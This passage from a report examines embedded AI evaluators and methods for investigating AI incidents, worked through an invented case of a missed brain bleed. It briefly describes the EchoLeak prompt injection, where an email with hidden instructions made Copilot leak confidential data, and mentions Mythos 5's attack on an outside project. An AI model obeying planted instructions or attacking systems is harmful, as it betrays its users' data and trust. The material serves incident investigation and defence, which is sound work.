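In autumn 2026 two developers began giving outside evaluators some of the access that AISI lacked. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

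OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some redaction is reasonable, because a report on a security incident could reveal a weakness that others might exploit. But a company could also remove the details readers need to judge its own part in the incident. If an evaluator found that a model misbehaved after a particular change in training, for example, the company could redact the change as a trade secret. The published report would still include the criticism of the model, but readers could not check the cause or look for it in other models. The evaluator could limit this problem by stating how much the company had removed and whether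 the missing material affected the conclusions.

The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the evaluators' authority. Examiners work for a regulator and have legal powers, whereas these evaluators have access only by agreement with the company. METR's contract to investigate the four earlier Anthropic incidents initially ran for eight weeks, with an extension only if both sides agreed. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as needed, but an investigator with statutory powers would not have to rely on that intention.

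Embedded evaluators could face the conflict that Carpenter described at the FDA. If a team judges a model acceptable before release and later investigates an incident involving it, a finding against the model may also be a finding against the team's own work. Developers could avoid this by asking one organisation to assess a model and another to investigate its failures. OpenAI already has agreements with four organisations, although few have the skills for either job.

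## Methods of root cause analysis that guard against the bias

An investigator with no stake in an approval can still stop looking for causes too early. Root cause analysis, a structured inquiry into the underlying causes of an incident, should prevent this, but in practice it often stops at the last person who could have avoided the harm. Several methods, mostly from forensic science and engineering, could take an investigation further, but few have a track record on real AI incidents.

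An invented case shows how these methods might work together. A 71-year-old man falls at home and has a CT scan of his head at 2 a.m. The hospital uses an FDA-cleared AI tool that checks each scan for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's queue. It raises no alert. The radiologist reads the scan two hours later and sees no bleed, so the man goes home. He returns the next evening with severe brain damage. On a second look, the first scan shows a thin bleed along the inside of the skull.

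### Where an ordinary review stops

The hospital's review team asks why the man went home and finds that the radiologist missed the bleed. It asks why again and finds that the radiologist was near the end of a night shift and spent only two minutes on the scan. The team identifies the root cause as a failure to follow hospital policy, which requires a full reading of every scan whatever the tool shows. It recommends a reminder and a training session. The team writes one sentence about the tool, noting that it was FDA-cleared and raised no alert, but doesn't ask why it raised none.

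Real hospital reviews often recommend training or reminding staff rather than changing the system. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on local healthcare investigations, found that less than 7% of recommendations were strong or focused on the system, such as standardising equipment. *Our first review*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, found that when panels named staff behaviour as a root cause, they usually recommended discussing the incident at a meeting or re-educating the staff. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic after unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist, but the panel never established what had been unclear. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* reports that training and policy reminders were also the most common result in the United States.

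A panel may make weak recommendations even when it has judged the cause correctly, for example because it knew that the equipment was at fault but had no money to replace it. The antibiotic case is better evidence of misjudgment, because the panel didn't ask the obvious next question.

The form that investigators fill in can make this worse. *An illusion of objectivity in workplace investigation* (2019) reports an experiment in which professionals and students investigated a simulated industrial accident by searching a database of evidence. Participants who recorded the causes on a common checklist of substandard actions and conditions identified them less accurately and blamed the worker more than those who wrote freely. Professionals who used the checklist also looked at fewer pieces of evidence. Neither form removed the effect of having read that the worker or the equipment had an unsafe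 history. The accident involved no AI and no approval, but participants could choose which evidence to look at, unlike in MacLean's tyre experiment.

The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Traps for investigators* warns against stopping early, calling human error "the starting point, not the end point". CSA Group's *Understanding and Addressing Bias Evaluation Tool* (2022), a Canadian checklist for workplace investigations, asks whether investigators might find individual fault more plausible than hazardous conditions. It also lists previous knowledge of the equipment as a possible source of bias, though most of the investigators MacLean surveyed considered it an advantage. Warnings alone are probably not enough, since MacLean's training had mixed results.

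### Preserving the records

The hospital should first save the scan, the tool's logs and the exact version of the software, before an update replaces it.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that firms keep detailed records of AI agents, including all inputs and outputs of each component, the model's written reasoning, timestamps, settings such as random seeds, and a log of changes between versions. Investigators would also need to know which outside tools the agent used and what errors those tools returned. Because complete logs are costly to store and contain private data, the researchers suggest keeping them for a limited period, or longer for risky uses or when an incident needs investigation. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. That would be long enough for the man with the bleed, who came back the next day, but not for a patient whose missed cancer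 came to light a year later.

Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to one real case, EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Using only public information, they could identify what evidence was missing, but could not determine whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had recognized the commands as malicious and complied anyway. These two failures would need different repairs.

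Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a similar procedure for hospitals, based on the meetings where surgeons discuss cases that went wrong. Clinicians record what the tool produced, what a safe output would have been and what they did next. Investigators then add technical details, including the tool's approved use and its actual use. "Approved" here mainly means approved by the hospital, so investigators would have to check separately what the FDA had cleared. If logs are missing, investigators continue the review but record the gap, where relevant, as a weakness in the hospital's governance. This is a good rule because missing logs would otherwise favour an explanation that doesn't depend on them, usually that the clinician made a mistake.

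Nobody has yet reported using this procedure on a real incident. Mui and colleagues tried it on five invented cases in which AI models had given unsafe advice about medication. Two clinicians classified each case in four ways and agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. The cases were also easy in that the reviewers never had to separate the tool's contribution from a person's, because the AI's advice was plainly wrong and no clinician had acted on it.

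In the invented case, the logs show that the tool did analyse the scan. It gave a score of 0.31, below the 0.50 needed to trigger an alert. The hospital had installed a new version of the software three weeks earlier. At about the same time, it had changed its scanner settings, so the tool now received slices 5 mm thick instead of 2.5 mm.

### A table of competing explanations

Before testing anything, the review team writes down every plausible explanation, with the evidence that would count for and against it.

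| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist missed a bleed that nearly all colleagues would see | Colleagues see it without being told the outcome | Many colleagues miss it too |
| The tool never analysed the scan | No result in the log | A score in the log |
| The update made the tool worse | The previous version raises an alert | Both versions miss the bleed |
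| The thicker slices hid the bleed from the tool | The tool raises an alert on thinner slices | It misses the bleed on thinner slices too |
| The approval wrongly assumed that radiologists would fully read scans without an alert | Reading times fell after the tool arrived | Reading times stayed the same |

The log already rules out the second explanation, but several of the others could be true together. Investigators have to add the last one deliberately, because they are unlikely to think of it from reading the tool's log or the radiologist's statement.

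There is some evidence that this kind of exercise helps with the search. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* tested brief prompts that asked police professionals to reconstruct events from the evidence or to look for evidence that would prove them wrong. The prompts did not directly reduce bias in their judgements, but they did make the next steps the police proposed more objective. A table like the one above might therefore do more to stop an inquiry from ending early than to correct its conclusions. Its effect could be larger than that of a brief prompt because it demands more, with a specific test named in each row. The police study used a written case, not a live investigation.

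### Findings before background information

*Letter to the Editor* (2015) proposed that forensic examiners use linear sequential unmasking, which means analysing the evidence itself before seeing anything that might suggest the answer. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed letter before seeing the suspect's handwriting. A later version covers all kinds of expert judgement and, according to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first.

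The method delays relevant information but does not withhold it. This makes it suitable for handling an approval, which is relevant evidence but could also influence how an analyst reads the logs.

The FBI moved towards a linear approach after its examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing* cites an official finding that circular reasoning played a role, since knowing the suspect's print can affect what an examiner sees in the print from the scene. Information from a machine can also influence judgment. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants judged faces more alike when they believed the technology had scored them as similar, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

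One person leads the hospital's review and has all the information about the case. The lead gives a software analyst the scan, the tool and its log, but withholds the tool's clearance status, the maker's explanation and what happened to the patient. The analyst runs the scan through the same version of the tool, gets 0.31 again, and records that the tool consistently misses this bleed. The analyst also records a confidence level so that any later change of mind is visible.

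*Reducing the impact of cognitive bias in decision making* (Kunkler and Roy, 2023) describes forensic "line-ups", in which examiners receive the suspect's sample among several from people known to be innocent. The hospital could investigate the radiologist's mistake in a similar way, by hiding the man's scan among 59 others and asking ten radiologists to read them all at their usual pace. Suppose four miss the bleed. If radiologists normally missed only 5% of such bleeds, the probability of at least four misses among ten would be about 1 in 1,000. The bleed was evidently hard to see, so retraining one radiologist would not solve the problem. Tests like this with ordinary airline crews could have checked Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

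Forensic laboratories have used sequential unmasking, but there seem to be no trials of it in accident investigation. Lea and colleagues call more generally for research on managing cognitive bias among patient safety investigators. MacLean and Schael see value in managing what workplace investigators know.

### Replaying the incident

The analyst now runs the software on the scan again, changing one thing at a time. The previous version gives 0.33 and no alert, so the update did not cause the miss. The current version gives 0.74 on thinner slices, which the hospital can rebuild from the scanner's raw data. With those slices, the tool would have raised an alert.

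The result from one scan could be due to chance, so the analyst also tests 200 older scans with confirmed bleeds. The tool misses 16 of them (8%) on thin slices and 44 (22%) on thick ones. Other patients are therefore at risk, and the hospital should restore the old scanner settings without waiting for the final report.

A replay cannot show whether an alert would have led to the right diagnosis, because nobody can rerun the radiologist's night shift. That remains a matter of judgement, but an alert probably would have done so, because it would have moved the scan up the queue and prompted a closer look.

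Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, turn this kind of reasoning into a formal method for groups of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, and the system seals them into a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. When something goes wrong, Audita first discards actions whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the harm, and replays the incident to check. An agent's degree of responsibility is

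1 / (number of actions in the set + number of other facts held fixed for the test).

In the hospital case, correcting either miss would probably have prevented the harm. Each miss therefore forms a set of one, with nothing else held fixed, and the tool and the radiologist each get a degree of 1. If two robots had each pushed a worker hard enough to cause the same injury, changing only one push would not prevent the injury. The set would contain both pushes, and each robot would get 1/2. These degrees need not add up to 100%. This is an advantage over forms that ask investigators to divide the cause, because proof against the radiologist does not weaken the finding against the tool.

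Audita treats an agent as culpable only if it was a cause and also broke a duty that somebody had registered in advance. An approval could bias the result by influencing which duties are registered. If the hospital registers only the duties in the tool's specification, which are to analyse every scan and report any score of 0.50 or more, Audita would classify the tool as a cause but not culpable, because it did both. If the duties also included warning about unsuitable scans, the tool would be culpable on the same facts. Du and Chen found that changing only the standard of duty changed the finding on culpability in 69.8% of cases. Registering only the rules that applied to MCAS could similarly have cleared Boeing, because both reviews of MCAS's compliance found that the company had followed them.

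Audita assigned responsibility without error in Du and Chen's benchmark of simulated robot incidents, which is based on the structure of 42 public accident records. But the benchmark defines responsibility in much the same way as Audita does, so this result shows that the calculation works, not that human investigators would agree with it. On records of real AI agents' failures that nobody could replay, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time, no better than language models that only read the logs.

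Exact replay also requires unchanged software that gives the same output every time. An image-reading tool may meet this condition, but many commercial language models do not, so investigators must repeat the replay and report how often the result changes. The UK AI Security Institute did this for a real incident when it replayed Mythos 5's attack on an outside software project, varying the information and instructions.

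### Comparing the approval with actual use

Only now does the analyst open the approval file, to compare its assumptions with what happened in the hospital.

| What the approval assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Slices no thicker than 2.5 mm | 5 mm slices, which the tool accepted without a warning |
| The tool only reorders the queue, and radiologists read every scan in full | The typical reading time for scans without an alert fell from four minutes to two |

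The radiologist's two-minute reading, which the first review treated as a personal failure, was normal for the department. The hospital had a policy of full readings, but its staff had gradually come to rely on the tool.

To understand how this happened, the team needs to look beyond the tool and the radiologist. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, designed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) for this purpose. It treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard. Investigators draw a diagram of everyone and everything that should have controlled the hazard, from the regulator down to the equipment. For each part, they ask what it was responsible for, how it contributed, what information it had and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for problems that affect several parts at once, such as poor communication, and recommend changes.

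In this case, the diagram would include the FDA, the maker, the hospital's managers, the scanner staff, the radiologist and the tool. The scanner staff chose thicker slices to save storage space and had no reason to think this affected the AI. The maker had stated the limit in its manual but had not programmed the tool to reject unsuitable scans. The managers watched how quickly radiologists worked and welcomed the faster pace. Each decision seems reasonable on its own, and a review that stopped at the radiologist would have missed them all.

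Analysts have used CAST on real accidents, including a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in the Netherlands. These cases show that investigators can use it, but not that its findings are more accurate than those of other methods. CAST requires people who know the whole system, and its diagrams can include so many contributors that readers can't tell which ones mattered most.

Mui and colleagues' "tool-in-loop attribution" is a smaller version of the same idea. Reviewers trace the case from the input through the tool's output, its presentation on screen, the user's interpretation and the resulting action, and identify where the risk entered or spread. In this case, the risk entered with the scanner settings and spread through the missing warning and the short reading time. The hospital would then monitor its reading times and ask the maker for an automatic check on slice thickness.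 It might still retrain its radiologists.

### Recording how much the approval counted

The last step is for investigators to write down how much weight they gave the approval and why. Kunkler and Roy advise forensic scientists to record what background information they learned, when they learned it and how it may have affected their analysis. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) offers a worksheet for managing such information, which an accident investigator could adapt.

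In the hospital's entry, the analyst might record that before opening the file, they were 90% confident that the tool's miss contributed to the harm. The file showed that the tests had covered only slices up to 2.5 mm, so the analyst gave the approval no weight for this scan and remained 90% confident.

The approval would have mattered more if the slices had been thin. If the file had reported that the tool missed 8% of bleeds in testing, a single miss would not be a sign of a new fault, because the regulator had accepted that some would occur. The miss would still have contributed to the harm, and the record should state these two findings separately.

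If the analyst's confidence had instead dropped from 90% to 30% after opening the file, a reader could ask which test result justified the change, and "the tool is FDA-cleared" would not be enough of an answer.

### Objections to the method

Approval files contain useful hazard analysis, and an analyst who can't see them may waste time rediscovering known problems. In the invented case, the file would have pointed to slice thickness on the first day. The review lead should read the file early so that the hospital can save the right evidence and protect other patients, but the analyst should wait. The team should still write its own list of explanations first, because a file can also mislead by leaving hazards out. Boeing's failure analysis, for example, did not include false readings from a single sensor.

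Some forensic scientists object more generally to withholding background information, arguing that such information makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply from Bill Thompson, whose model shows that if irrelevant information makes an examiner more willing to declare a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. This reply is weaker for safety approvals, because official test results are relevant. It supports giving investigators the approval file later rather than withholding it altogether.

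Blinding is also often impossible. An American analyst will guess that a hospital's imaging tool has clearance, and may recognise the product from its screen. Crime scene investigators face a similar difficulty, and *Decision-making at the crime scene* concludes that it is still unclear how sequential unmasking would work for them. But an analyst who guesses that a tool has clearance still doesn't know what the tests covered or how the maker explains the incident, so those details are worth hiding. If they can't be hidden, the analyst can record what they knew at each stage. CSA Group also suggests asking other people to review the decisions with identifiers removed, which a hospital could do after the main investigation.

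Ten radiologists reading 60 scans each, at three minutes a scan, would need 30 hours in total, which is too much for every near miss. A hospital could reserve this step for deaths, severe injuries and repeated failures, or put scans from several incidents into one batch. Saving the logs, writing the table and rerunning the scan take much less time, and in the invented case they would have been enough to find the problem with the slices.

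The most serious objection is that the method may overcorrect against the system. Investigators using it look for faults in the system, and anyone who looks hard enough at complex software will find some. MacLean's training was meant to reduce one error but increased another, and this method could do the same. An analyst who never learned of the approval would also tend to overestimate the chance of a system fault, so the analyst must see the approval file before making the final judgement.

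Hospitals could check for overcorrection by occasionally giving analysts cases in which the tool is known to have worked properly. If the analysts often blamed the tool, the method would need changing. The radiologist's reading should also stay in the table as a possible cause until evidence counts against it. If all ten colleagues had seen the bleed immediately, the radiologist's reading would have been a much more important cause, even though the tool had missed the bleed too.

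### AI tools that help with the analysis

Investigators may save time by asking an AI system to draft the explanations or judge the logs, but language models have shown a bias toward blaming someone. When Du and Chen gave them simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, the models named a culprit every time, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none". Du and Chen tested older open models, so current ones may do better.

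The subtler risk is that people stop thinking of explanations the AI left out. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes four ways an AI draft can narrow a safety analysis. Engineers adopt the draft's categories, spend most of their time checking its contents, doubt any hazard they find that it doesn't mention, and get less time from managers who have seen how fast the AI works. Siddique argues that these effects multiply. For example, if three of them each left engineers with 80% of their ability to find further hazards, only about 51% would remain.

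This is a theoretical model of safety analysis before a product's release. Siddique did not test it on engineers, and only estimated that they would spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the draft. But the mechanisms resemble automation bias and could plausibly affect investigators too. In the invented case, an AI draft might list fatigue, a faint bleed and a software error but omit the scanner settings, which only the hospital's own staff knew about. The team might then check those three causes carefully without ever talking to the scanner staff.

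Siddique's model supports having people and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, or having people finish their own analysis before asking the AI what they missed. In the second arrangement, people may still drop a good idea because the AI did not back it, so the team should keep every explanation in the table until a test rules it out.

The order matters even more if the maker used a similar AI system to write the hazard analysis in the approval file. Both documents could then omit the same hazard, and an investigator might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.
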